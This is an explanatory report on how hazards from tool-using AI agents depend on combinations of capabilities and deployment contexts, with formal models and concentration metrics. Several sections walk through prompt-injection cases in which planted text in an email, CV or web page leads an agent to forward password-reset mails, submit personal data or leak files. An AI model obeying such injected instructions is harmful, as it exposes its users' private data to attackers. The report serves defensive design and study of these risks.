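# How AI-agent hazards are distributed across capability combinations and deployment contexts

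## What are a hazard, a capability combination and a deployment context?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions over several steps, such as searching a database, editing a file or paying a bill. An agent can send a letter as well as draft it, while a plain chatbot can only draft it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that the term has no settled definition and offers a similar working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal.

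Agents do harm through what they can read, change and send, and many known hazards need several of these at once. For example, an agent can leak confidential files only if it can both read them and send information out. People who build or regulate agents would like to know whether hazards gather in a few combinations of capabilities or spread evenly over many, because if they gather, a handful of restrictions might remove most of the danger. The answer depends a good deal on what "hazard", "combination" and "gather" mean, and research communities use these words differently.

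### An office assistant

Suppose an office worker has an assistant that can read her mail, open web pages and send messages in her name. The assistant runs on a language model, which produces only text. To read mail, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans, calls a tool if it decides to, and uses the result in the next round.

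If the worker asks for replies to anything urgent from overnight, the assistant might make eight tool calls to list the new messages, open four of them, follow a link in one to check a date, and send two replies. A trajectory is the full record of the task, including the worker's request, the model's messages, the tool calls and their results. A corpus is a fixed collection of trajectories that developers assemble to train or test agents. In every corpus, someone chose the tasks and which tools the agent had for each.

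The tools often come from MCP servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common open standard for connecting models to outside software, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. The protocol's *Server concepts* page explains that an application requests the server's list of tools, each with a name, a description and defined inputs, and the model can then request any of them. A sendEmail tool, for instance, takes a recipient, a subject and a body. One server can offer several tools, so connecting a single MCP server for email may let the assistant both read and send messages.

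Data can also reach a model without a tool call. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) separates tools, which the model controls, from "resources" such as file contents, which the surrounding application attaches and manages. Anyone who infers what an agent can read from its tool calls alone will therefore miss a confidential document that the application attached.

### Capability and model ability

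The assistant's capabilities are the things it can do in its deployment because someone gave it a tool or a permission. A model ability is a skill the model has regardless of its tools, such as writing persuasive prose or finding flaws in software. If the worker revokes the tool for sending mail, the assistant loses that capability, but the model can still write mail as well as before.

Much of the literature uses "capability" to mean what this report calls model ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at something when it "tried". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, defines capabilities as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions. Neither definition considers what the system has been given access to. *With Great Capabilities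 Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) comes closer to the meaning needed here, defining capabilities as actions that a system can carry out by itself using the tools and resources it has access to. But its list of capabilities includes planning, which is a model ability.

We count capabilities rather than tools because the two don't correspond one to one. Khoo and colleagues point out that many rival search tools do much the same job, while a single server for the code-hosting site GitHub lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit code. Stein (2026) observes in *How are AI agents used?* that ChatGPT can access a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool if the user supplies login details, or through a code-execution tool that holds access tokens. Similarly, if the office assistant's browser can click and type, and the worker has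 left it logged in to her webmail, removing both mail tools barely changes what the assistant can do.

A capability combination is the set of capabilities available at the same time to one agent or a group of cooperating agents. If one assistant reads mail and passes summaries to another that sends messages, the pair has both capabilities, though neither assistant has both. Three capabilities can form seven combinations, counting single ones, and the ten "interaction" and "operational" capabilities on Khoo and colleagues' list can form 1,023.

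### Prompt injection

Much of the worry about assistants like this one concerns prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that an agent will read, to try to make it do something its user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it in nearly these terms. The attack is possible because a language model takes in everything as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model has no inherent line between instructions and data and only predicts the next piece of text. The post gives the example of a recruiting system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the system may do so.

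Real attempts can be wordier. OpenAI reproduces an email that outside security researchers reported to it in 2025. The email poses as a follow-up on restructuring paperwork. Alongside ordinary chores, it claims that the reader's "assistant tool" has full authorization to process employee profiles, and asks the tool to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system".

The office assistant could receive such a message at any time, and what happens next depends partly on its capabilities. OpenAI's engineers borrow the idea of source and sink from software security. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system (here the email), and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context (here sending). David C gives an upper bound on the impact of an injection, which is the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to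 the tools.

Model ability also matters. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of that try to extract secret information from a ChatGPT conversation fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. These refusals make leaks less frequent, but removing a tool prevents any leak through that tool.

Some hazards arise without an attacker. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent with three tools, for listing events, changing events and sending email. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent is right to move the meeting, and every tool works as its designer intended, but the agent's notice to colleagues discloses the appointment.

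### Hazard, incident and risk

A hazard is a condition or behaviour that could lead to harm, whether or not it does. An incident is a recorded event in which an agent caused harm or acted without authorization on a real system. The restructuring email is a hazard while it sits in a mailbox that the assistant can read. If the assistant copies out the address and prepares to submit it, but the worker declines to approve the step, the assistant's behaviour is hazardous but no incident has occurred. If the submission goes out and somebody records it, the event is an incident.

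These definitions are close to those in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which uses "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential harm. They differ in borderline cases because an OECD incident requires harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. If the assistant had sent the address to a server that no longer exists, there might have been no such harm, but the assistant would still have acted without authorization on a real system.

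Risk adds likelihood and severity to the idea of a hazard. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives the example of an explosion at a chemical plant, which is a more significant risk if the plant is in a densely populated area. The risk can therefore change with the surroundings while the hazard stays the same.

Other sources use "hazard" in different senses, which would make comparisons of counts misleading. Khoo and colleagues mean the resulting impact, such as a data breach. In system-theoretic process analysis, a safety-engineering method that researchers have begun to apply to AI, a hazard is a system state that will lead to losses under worst-case environmental conditions (*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, 2026). An assistant can stay in such a state for months, so a rate of hazards per session only makes sense for hazardous events, which have a beginning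 and can recur.

### The same assistant in three places

The safety engineers' definition makes the surroundings part of the hazard. A deployment context is where and how an agent runs. *The Loss of Control Playbook* defines it by intended use and environment. In its military example, a system that transliterates archival documents and a system that helps to select targets share an environment, but only the targeting system is in what the report calls a high-stakes context. A full description also covers users, data, network access, oversight and how reversible the agent's actions are.

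Suppose the office assistant first runs in a test sandbox. The letters in its mailbox are invented, the web pages are local copies, and outgoing messages are saved to a file that a researcher reads later. The assistant has all three capabilities and may follow every injected instruction. As long as it can't send anything outside the sandbox, no environmental conditions can turn that behaviour into a leak of anyone's private mail. The only result is that the researcher learns something about how the model behaves.

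The same behaviour in a private mailbox exposes a person's personal information. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a very similar case, in which a user asks an agent to deal with the overnight emails. One of them contains an attack, and the agent finds the user's bank statements and sends them to the attacker.

In a hospital, an assistant can also cause harm without leaking anything, because people act on what it sends. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a governance framework for agents in January 2026, and The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a medical appointment for the wrong date, harming the patient's health. Confidentiality is also stricter in hospitals. Doshi and colleagues argue that with medical records even a low-likelihood risk may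 be unacceptable. But "hospital" alone is too broad a label, as "military" was, because it covers both an assistant that orders food for the canteen and one that handles referrals.

The hazards in these cases depend mostly on four features, including the data and network access. The data determine what can be lost. Network access determines who can get text to the agent and where the agent can send messages. Stein notes that an agent is more likely to encounter injected instructions when it uses the open web.

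Stein points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone has configured the system, not on which tools it has, so two assistants with identical tools can differ completely in how often a person checks their actions. ChatGPT's agent, for example, pauses for confirmation before a purchase, and on sensitive sites it stops if the user moves away from the tab. How well such checks work depends on the person doing the checking, and Doshi and colleagues warn that too many confirmation requests cause habituation.

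The fourth is reversibility. The worker can delete a bad draft or move a meeting back to its original time, but she cannot recall a message once a stranger has read it. IMDA lists reversibility, the scope of an agent's actions and its autonomy among the factors that risk depends on. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* adds the sensitivity of the domain, exposure to sensitive data and links to outside systems.

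### Three things "concentrated" can mean

Someone who says that agent hazards are concentrated may mean that few combinations are dangerous in principle. This is a claim about what an agent could bring about, and nobody needs usage records to check it. For the office assistant, take the leaking of private mail to an outsider as the forbidden result. It requires reading mail and some way out. Sending is one way out, and opening web pages can be another, because the address of a requested page can itself carry text. Three of the seven combinations therefore allow the leak: mail with sending, mail with web pages, and all three together. (The last is a case of what security writers call the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside.)

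The proportion can change even when a new tool adds no danger, though. If the assistant also has a calculator, six of the fifteen possible combinations are dangerous, but there is no new way to leak anything. Counting only minimal unsafe sets, which stop being dangerous if they lose any one member, avoids inflating the count. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) builds a formal framework around this kind of analysis.

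The claim may instead be that only a few combinations account for most hazardous events, or that only a few have a high rate of events per use. Checking either claim requires records, and the two measures can rank combinations in opposite orders. The figures below are invented, for a firm that runs three versions of the assistant.

| Capabilities held | Sessions | Hazardous events | Share of events | Events per 1,000 sessions |
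| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mail, sending | 90,000 | 90 | 60% | 1 |
| Mail, sending, web | 9,000 | 45 | 30% | 5 |
| Mail, sending, web, payments | 1,000 | 15 | 10% | 15 |

The plainest version causes the largest share of events but has the lowest rate per session of the three. The version with payments causes one event in ten, but its rate is fifteen times that of the plainest version. All three can in principle leak mail, so the first kind of claim does not distinguish between them. A firm would use the share to decide where to send its reviewers and the rate to decide whether to grant another employee the payments version. Any index of concentration will differ between the two columns.

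The rate depends on what counts as a use. Exposure, the rate's denominator, can be counted in sessions, runs or single tool calls. It can include every session in which the assistant had a capability or only those in which it used it. Suppose the middle version opened a web page in only 1,500 of its 9,000 sessions, and all 45 events occurred in those. Its rate would then be 30 per 1,000 sessions, six times the figure in the table.

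A high rate also would not show by itself that the combination caused it. The firm may use the version with payments in its accounts department, where strangers send invoices all day, and a version without payments might do just as badly there. To tell the two explanations apart, the firm would have to run different combinations in the same department, or the same combination in several departments.

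## Why would hazards come from combinations rather than single capabilities?

The usual example of a hazard that needs several capabilities at once is the theft of private data through prompt injection. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", named this case in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

### The lethal trifecta

Willison's three ingredients are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker can get in front of the model. In his example, an attacker emails an assistant and says its user wants his password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted from the inbox.

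The theft requires all three capabilities. If the attacker's email can't reach the model, the assistant never receives the instruction. If the assistant can't find the password-reset emails, it can follow the instruction but has nothing worth forwarding. If it can't put text somewhere the attacker can read, it might copy every reset email into a draft, but the draft would stay in the user's own mailbox.

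The external channel is easy to overlook. Willison points out that an agent can send data out by loading an image, calling an outside service, or showing the user a link to click. He lists seventeen products and features in which researchers had found such attacks, and says vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the channel. These fixes are informal evidence for his account, because blocking one ingredient was usually enough to stop the reported attack, even though the products still handled private data and the models could still mistake an attacker's text for an instruction.

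### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously, and a person or another reliable check should approve its actions. Willison is stricter, at least with users who assemble their own tools. He tells them to avoid the combination entirely.

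Meta's properties are broader than Willison's ingredients. Suppose an attacker injects an instruction to wipe a customer database. An agent can carry it out without an external channel, and so without having the full trifecta. Under Meta's rule, the database is a sensitive system and deletion is a change of state, so an agent that also reads untrusted text has all three properties.

But an agent can satisfy the rule and still do damage. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that runs code on production systems with little human checking. It has B and C, and filters keep untrusted data away from it, but they don't stop it from deleting the wrong table by mistake. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems that the rule does not address. The calendar agent in the previous section also told colleagues about a medical appointment without an attacker's involvement.

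Another example is a research assistant with A and C, which fills in forms and sends requests to arbitrary web addresses. Meta runs it in a sandboxed browser without the user's logins. A hostile page could perhaps still get it to post spam on other people's sites. Meta would answer that the rule is only meant to prevent the worst consequences of prompt injection, and its list of exclusions includes spam. That's a reasonable limit for a design rule, but it means that neither set of three properties covers every dangerous combination. Willison and Meta both argue from how attacks work, and neither reports how often agents with all three properties cause harm.

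Exposure to untrusted content is partly a capability and partly a feature of the deployment context. For example, Meta suggests protecting an email assistant by letting it process mail only from trusted senders. This changes whose messages reach the assistant, but its mail tool could stay the same.

### A formal version

*Safety is Non-Compositional*, by Cosimo Spera of the company Minerva CQ, expresses this kind of reasoning mathematically. An ordinary directed graph can use an arrow to show that capability u leads to capability v, but it can't show that v requires two capabilities at once without an artificial node that means "both". Spera therefore uses a directed hypergraph, in which an arrow can start from a set of capabilities. An arrow (S, T) means that an agent with every capability in S also obtains every capability in T.

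The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything an agent can reach from A. The computation starts with A, adds what each arrow points to if the arrow's entire starting set is present, and repeats until nothing changes. In Spera's worked example, a travel agent begins with a parsed request and a user profile. Booking a flight requires both an optimised price and a visa check. After five rounds the agent has reached all twelve capabilities in the example, including a discounted package that needs three separate bookings.

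Next, someone chooses a forbidden set F of results that the agent must never reach. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing in F, and the safe region is the collection of all safe sets. Removing a capability from a safe set always leaves a safe set, because the removal can't let the agent reach new results. The minimal unsafe sets therefore describe the whole boundary of the safe region. These are the unsafe sets that become safe if they lose any one member, and a set is unsafe exactly when it contains at least one of them.

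The central theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof uses two nodes, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden node f, and one arrow from {u₁, u₂} to f.

1. From {u₁} alone the arrow doesn't fire, because u₂ is missing. The closure is {u₁}, which is safe.
2. From {u₂} alone it doesn't fire either, and the closure is {u₂}, which is also safe.
3. From {u₁, u₂} the arrow fires and the closure is {u₁, u₂, f}, which is unsafe.

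If every arrow started from a single capability, anything reachable from the union of two capability sets would already be reachable from one of them. The same reasoning applies to cooperating agents, whose capabilities count as one combined set.

To write the trifecta in this form, let P be private data, U untrusted content, E an external channel and f the theft, with one arrow from {P, U, E} to f. Of the eight subsets of {P, U, E}, only the full set is unsafe, and removing any member makes it safe, so it is a minimal unsafe set. A tester who tried each member alone and then every pair would find no theft. For this hypergraph, "at most two of three" describes the safe region exactly.

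Destructive actions need further arrows. Let D be the power to delete mail, and add an arrow from {U, D} to lost mail to represent an attacker who asks the assistant to empty the inbox. The set {U, D} is then a minimal unsafe set with two members. If the assistant might also delete mail by mistake, the analyst has to add an arrow from D alone, and {U, D} is no longer minimal because D is unsafe without U. The size of a minimal unsafe set thus depends on which routes to harm the analyst has written down, and the framework does not supply them.

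Spera's model also leaves out time. Meta describes an agent that browses the web freely, then permanently loses its ability to communicate, and then gains access to internal systems. It never has all three properties at once. Spera's model still classifies it as unsafe, because capabilities in the model persist once an agent has them. Checking each moment separately wouldn't work either, because it would pass an agent that read internal files, lost access to them, and then went online with their contents still in its context.

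### Much of this is old

*Safety is Non-Compositional* acknowledges that the link between this kind of closure and logical inference is classical, citing a 1976 theorem by van Emden and Kowalski. It also notes that researchers in formal verification have studied the safety of composed systems for decades. Spera claims only to give the first formal proof for combinations of capabilities, and calls the proof's simplicity a strength. That is partly fair, but the three-node example shows little more than that an outcome can require two conditions together.

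A follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), proves that the framework is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a rule language for databases. The trifecta's arrow becomes a rule that if the agent has P, U and E, then it has f. The closure is the set of facts that follow from the rules. A minimal unsafe set is what Datalog researchers call a minimal witness, a set of starting facts that together derive the forbidden result but no longer do if any one is removed. The central theorem becomes the familiar point that two sets of premises can together prove something that neither proves alone. The translation is useful in practice because database researchers already have methods for updating such derivations when one rule changes, without starting again.

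Security engineers face the same problem when they write permissions. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a policy that lets someone have permission to read sensitive data or to publish externally, but not both. A program that checks each permission separately against an approved list will approve the forbidden pair.

Two other papers reach similar conclusions from different starting points, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on Spera's definitions. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) models agents that can send each other numbers, and counts a system as unsafe if any agent requests a dangerous program. It constructs two numbered families of agents. Every agent is safe alone on every input, but a pair with one agent from each family is unsafe exactly when their numbers match. With a hundred agents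 in each family, 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs would be unsafe, and no test of a single agent would show which ones.

*Runaway Reaction* (2026) examines skills, packaged procedures that users can add to an agent. Two skills that are safe together are each safe alone, but skills that are safe alone may be unsafe together. The paper counts the ordered arrangements of capabilities that skills allow. If two skills have two capabilities each and share none, each skill allows 4 arrangements and the pair allows 64, so anyone who vets the skills separately never examines the other 56.

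### A claim that fails on its own example

The March 2026 text of *Safety is Non-Compositional* also claims that closure gain, the number of items that new capabilities add to the closure, is submodular. This means that a capability adds at most as much to a larger set as to a smaller one, which conflicts with the paper's main theorem. The three-node example is enough to test the claim.

| Starting capabilities | Closure | Size |
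| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Empty | 0 |
| u₁ | u₁ | 1 |
| u₂ | u₂ | 1 |
| u₁ and u₂ | u₁, u₂ and f | 3 |

Adding u₂ to the empty set increases the size of the closure by 1, but adding it to u₁ increases the size by 2, because u₁ and u₂ together also add f. Closure gain is therefore not submodular, since the gain from u₂ grows when u₁ is already present. The paper's proof applies a textbook result about rank functions to the size of the closure, which need not behave like a rank.

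The claim of diminishing returns fails even if we count only forbidden results. Two safe sets each reach zero forbidden results, so if returns diminished, their union would also reach zero and be safe. That would contradict the central theorem, which says that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. Arrows that require two capabilities at once cause both the increasing returns and the unsafe unions.

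This matters because submodularity is the usual justification for choosing things one at a time. Spera uses it to guarantee that a greedy method, which always picks the capability with the largest immediate gain, gets at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible total. Consider an example where two of four capabilities can be chosen, and the total counts the chosen capabilities plus the results they unlock. A and B each unlock one result alone, while C and D unlock nothing alone but ten results together. The greedy method picks A and B, because each adds 2 to the total immediately and C or D would add only 1. Its total is 4, which is 33% of the 12 that C and D would give.

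An auditor who ranks capabilities one at a time makes the same mistake. In the trifecta, adding an ingredient to an agent that has none or only one of the others causes no additional thefts, so the auditor would rank all three at the bottom. If a firm adds tools over several months and tests only the newest, whichever ingredient it adds last will seem to cause all the thefts, though a different ingredient would have seemed responsible if the firm had added it last.

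There are at least two more errors. Spera says that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would almost certainly rule out any method that is fast on every case. *Capability Safety as Datalog* repeats this. But there is an easy method, which is to compute the closure of the set and then compute it again with each member left out in turn. For the trifecta this takes four computations, and Spera's own algorithm does each of them quickly. (Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be slow, because there may be a great many.)

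*Safety is Non-Compositional* claims in a supporting lemma that any capability an agent can safely add is the only one it lacks for some arrow. The three-node example contradicts this, because an agent with no capabilities can safely add u₁ but lacks two capabilities for the only arrow. The paper relies on the lemma to prove that its audit method finds everything an agent can safely acquire, so that proof is invalid as written. The three-node proof and the definition of minimal unsafe sets are sound and don't depend on these claims.

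### Do running agents fail this way?

A hypergraph describes what is reachable, but a language model may do something else. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest experimental test. An agent's harness is everything around the model, including its memory, prompts, skills and tools, and some harnesses update themselves from experience. Zhang and colleagues tested whether two updates that are safe separately can be unsafe together. In their illustration, one update adds Bob to the group of people allowed to see bank accounts, and another adds a new account. Bob can see the new account only if both updates are in place.

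They ran four versions of each case: one with neither update, one with each update alone, and one with both. They kept only the cases in which the first three versions were safe and neither update alone made the agent worse at its task. None of the cases involved an attacker. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a security benchmark, 22 of the 157 remaining cases were unsafe with both updates, as were 2 of 11 and 19 of 1,243 on two other benchmarks. They also found 18 cases in which three updates failed together, although each update and each pair had passed.

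So the effect occurs in running agents as well as in theory. The experiment used one model, Qwen3-32B, and combined updates to prompts, memory and tools, so its percentages don't transfer to combinations of permissions. They also can't show that combinations are more hazardous than single components, because the design discards every case in which a single update was already unsafe. On AgentDojo, this filter left 157 of 600 cases.

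*Unsafe Only in Combination* proposes a test closer to the trifecta of untrusted text, private data and an outgoing tool. It describes a way to convert existing security benchmarks into matched versions that differ in which capabilities are present. An evaluator can then estimate how much of the combined risk is superadditive, meaning beyond the sum of the separate risks. This comparison suits the question, but it measures behaviour on benchmark tasks rather than in live use.

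### Existence is not concentration

The theorem shows that some combinations are unsafe even though their parts are safe. It doesn't show that such combinations are few or that they account for most harm. The number of minimal unsafe sets can vary widely. No minimal unsafe set can contain another, since the larger one would not be minimal. Under that condition, Sperner's theorem puts the maximum at 252 sets for ten capabilities and 184,756 for twenty. The maximum for ten occurs when every group of five is unsafe and every group of four is safe.

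The table shows how many of the 1,023 possible combinations of ten capabilities are unsafe under four invented patterns.

| Minimal unsafe sets | How many | Unsafe combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One particular capability | 1 | 512 |
| One particular group of three | 1 | 128 |
| Every pair | 45 | 1,013 |
| Every group of five | 252 | 638 |

Many combinations can be unsafe even if the list of minimal unsafe sets is short. If the only minimal unsafe set is a single capability, just over half of all combinations contain it. Spera's theorem is compatible with every row except the top one, where the union of two safe sets is always safe. In general, two safe sets can have an unsafe union only if some minimal unsafe set has at least two members, because only such a set splits into two safe parts.

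None of these numbers says how often anything happens. There could be 252 minimal unsafe sets while nearly all real agents hold just one of them, and then hazardous events would be highly concentrated. There could also be a single one that nobody ever deploys. (Spera does count conjunctive dependencies in two public benchmarks, but these are requirements of ordinary tasks and not hazards.)

### Where one capability ends and another begins

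A single tool can give an agent the whole trifecta. A coding agent with an unrestricted command line, on a machine with private files and an internet connection, can read the files, download a hostile web page and upload any data it can access. Someone who works with such agents might therefore argue that the hazard comes from how powerful a tool is, and that combinations are a distraction. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) partly supports this view. It calls what a system can do outside the chat window the most important question, and lists running terminal commands alongside sending email and making purchases. But it also says that a deployment that mixes untrusted content with instructions and private data is high-risk unless it has strong controls.

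The disagreement is partly about how to divide capabilities. Here are five tools, marked by which parts of the trifecta they would typically supply.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | External channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read mail | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read private files | Yes | No | No |
| Send mail | No | No | Yes |
| Open web pages | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unrestricted command line | Yes | Yes | Yes |

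There is one minimal unsafe set if we count by ingredient, and it has three members. If we count by tool, there are four: the command line alone, reading mail with sending mail, reading mail with opening web pages, and reading private files with opening web pages. None of these sets has three tools, even though the theft still needs three ingredients. A researcher who tallied thefts by tool might therefore report that most hazards come from pairs, or from one tool if most of the agents in the sample had a command line. A researcher who tallied the same thefts by ingredient could attribute them all to the same combination of three.

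Either researcher could divide capabilities more finely. Sending mail requires network access, a password and the freedom to choose a recipient, so it could count as three capabilities. Someone could also group everything an agent has under "office access" and count it as one. With labels that coarse, every hazard comes from a single capability, and there are no combinations for Spera's theorem to apply to.

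One sensible way to divide capabilities is by what an operator can grant or withhold separately. If a firm can only allow or forbid the command line as a whole, it is one capability for that firm. If the firm can run the command line without internet access, it is at least two, and cutting the connection stops the theft while leaving the tool in place. The command-line objection therefore doesn't refute the trifecta, because the attacker still needs all three ingredients and the operator can stop the attack by removing any one of them.

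The units that developers already use, such as updates and tools, may be the wrong ones for analyzing hazards. Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem with updates, because one update can change an agent's memory, instructions and tools together, and a safety analyst has to separate those effects. An agent's powers can also grow while its list of tools stays the same. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* points out that one call to an existing tool can create a new account or credential, which gives the agent new authority. A tool list read before that call would understate the combination of capabilities the agent has afterward.

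## How can concentration be measured?

Measuring concentration requires at least a count of sessions and hazardous events for each capability combination. The table below shows invented data for three combinations, P, Q and R. Each session counts once, under the full set of capabilities the agent had.

| Combination | Sessions | Hazardous events | Share of events | Events per 1,000 sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
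| P | 90,000 | 90 | 75% | 1 |
| Q | 9,000 | 9 | 7.5% | 1 |
| R | 1,000 | 21 | 17.5% | 21 |

### The share of the top k

The simplest measure is the share of events that the k most affected combinations account for. Number the combinations from the most events to the fewest, and write nᵢ for the events in combination i and N for all events. The top-k share is then

Cₖ = (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ) / N

Here C₁ is 90/120, or 75%, and C₂ is 111/120, or 92.5%. By this measure the hazards are highly concentrated in P, although P also has 90% of the sessions and R's rate is 21 times P's.

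As with the three versions of the office assistant, the share shows where the events are, and the rate shows how dangerous one more session would be. The rate also determines how many sessions a ban would eliminate for each event it prevents. Banning P would prevent 90 events but eliminate 1,000 sessions for each one, while banning R would eliminate only about 48 sessions per event.

### The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

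Economists use the Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient to describe unequal incomes, and both can be adapted to unequal risks. *Introducing risk inequality metrics in tuberculosis policy development* (Gomes, Oliveira and colleagues, 2019) orders a country's municipalities from lowest to highest tuberculosis rate, then plots the cumulative share of cases against the cumulative share of population. If every municipality had the same rate, this Lorenz curve would be a straight diagonal. The more the rates differ, the further the curve sags below it.

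The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the area under the diagonal. It is 0 if all rates are equal and approaches 1 if nearly all cases come from a tiny part of the population. Gomes and colleagues calculated 0.30 for Vietnam, 0.32 for Portugal and 0.46 for Brazil.

For agents, sessions take the place of people. Order the combinations from the lowest rate to the highest. Let xᵢ be combination i's share of sessions and Lᵢ the cumulative share of events up to and including i, with L₀ = 0. Then

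G = 1 − Σ xᵢ (Lᵢ₋₁ + Lᵢ)

| Combination | xᵢ | Lᵢ | xᵢ (Lᵢ₋₁ + Lᵢ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.90 | 0.750 | 0.67500 |
| Q | 0.09 | 0.825 | 0.14175 |
| R | 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.01825 |

The last column adds up to 0.835, so G is 0.165. This is low because 99% of sessions have the same rate, and the remaining 1% produce less than a fifth of the events.

A researcher without session counts can still compute a Gini coefficient from the events alone, treating the K combinations as equal units:

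G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |nᵢ − nⱼ| / (2KN)

For 90, 9 and 21 events this gives 0.45, compared with 0.165 for the exposure-weighted Gini. The two versions can also move in opposite directions. If the same 120 events were spread evenly across all sessions, so that R was no more hazardous than the other combinations, the exposure-weighted Gini would drop to 0, while the Gini of the counts would rise to 0.59. R's high rate makes the counts more even because it adds events to a combination that would otherwise have almost none. A Gini coefficient of hazards is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it accounts for exposure.

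One can also order the combinations by something other than their own hazard rate. *Methods to promote equity in health resource allocation* calls the result a concentration curve, and gives an example in which the poorest 20% of people account for 11.4% of health care use and the richest 20% for 27%. For agents, one could order sessions by the number of capabilities the agent held, to see whether hazards are concentrated in the larger combinations.

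### Interaction

R's high rate doesn't show that its capabilities are worse together than apart. One of them might be just as hazardous alone. To find out, an evaluator needs the rates with neither capability, with each one alone, and with both. Suppose these are:

| | Without second capability | With second capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without first capability | 1% | 3% |
| With first capability | 2% | 12% |

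On the additive scale, the first capability adds one percentage point to the baseline of 1% and the second adds two, so the expected rate with both is 4%. On the multiplicative scale, the first doubles the baseline and the second triples it, so the expected rate is 6%. The actual rate with both capabilities is 12%, which is higher than either expected rate.

*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) gives the standard formulas. In them, p₀₀ is the rate with neither factor, p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the rates with only one, and p₁₁ is the rate with both. Additive interaction is p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, which is 8 percentage points here. A positive value means that the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects. Multiplicative interaction is p₁₁p₀₀ / (p₁₀p₀₁), which is 2 here, and a value of 1 means no multiplicative interaction. Dividing the additive interaction by p₁₁ gives the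 proportion of the joint rate that is due to interaction, which is two thirds here.

If the rate with both capabilities were 5% instead, the direction of the interaction would depend on the scale, because 5% is above the additive expectation of 4% but below the multiplicative expectation of 6%. Lung cancer figures that VanderWeele and Knol reproduce show the same pattern. The risk was 0.11% with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.5% with both. The additive expectation is about 1.5% and the multiplicative about 5.8%, so the interaction is positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale.

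The multiplicative expectation minus the additive one equals (p₁₀ − p₀₀)(p₀₁ − p₀₀) / p₀₀. The difference is zero only if at least one factor has no effect alone. If both have an effect, the joint rate can match at most one expectation, so the factors must interact on at least one of the two scales. A report of "an interaction" between two capabilities therefore gives readers little information unless it names the scale.

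The additive scale is usually the better guide to where to intervene. In the 5% case, suppose a firm can remove the first capability from 1,000 sessions. In sessions with both capabilities, the rate would fall from 5% to 3%, preventing 20 events. In sessions with the first alone, it would fall from 2% to 1%, preventing ten. Choosing by ratio would wrongly prioritise the sessions with one capability, because the rate there falls by half, compared with 40% in sessions with both. VanderWeele and Knol similarly note that removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, although the risk ratios suggest the opposite.

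Researchers often report the multiplicative scale anyway. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies, in which 61% assessed interaction but only one reported an additive measure. They attribute this to convenience, because standard logistic regression software produces the multiplicative measure automatically. In *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, Knol and VanderWeele (2012) complain that studies often give too little information to judge interaction on either scale. Publishing all four rates, with the number of sessions behind each, would supply most of the missing information.

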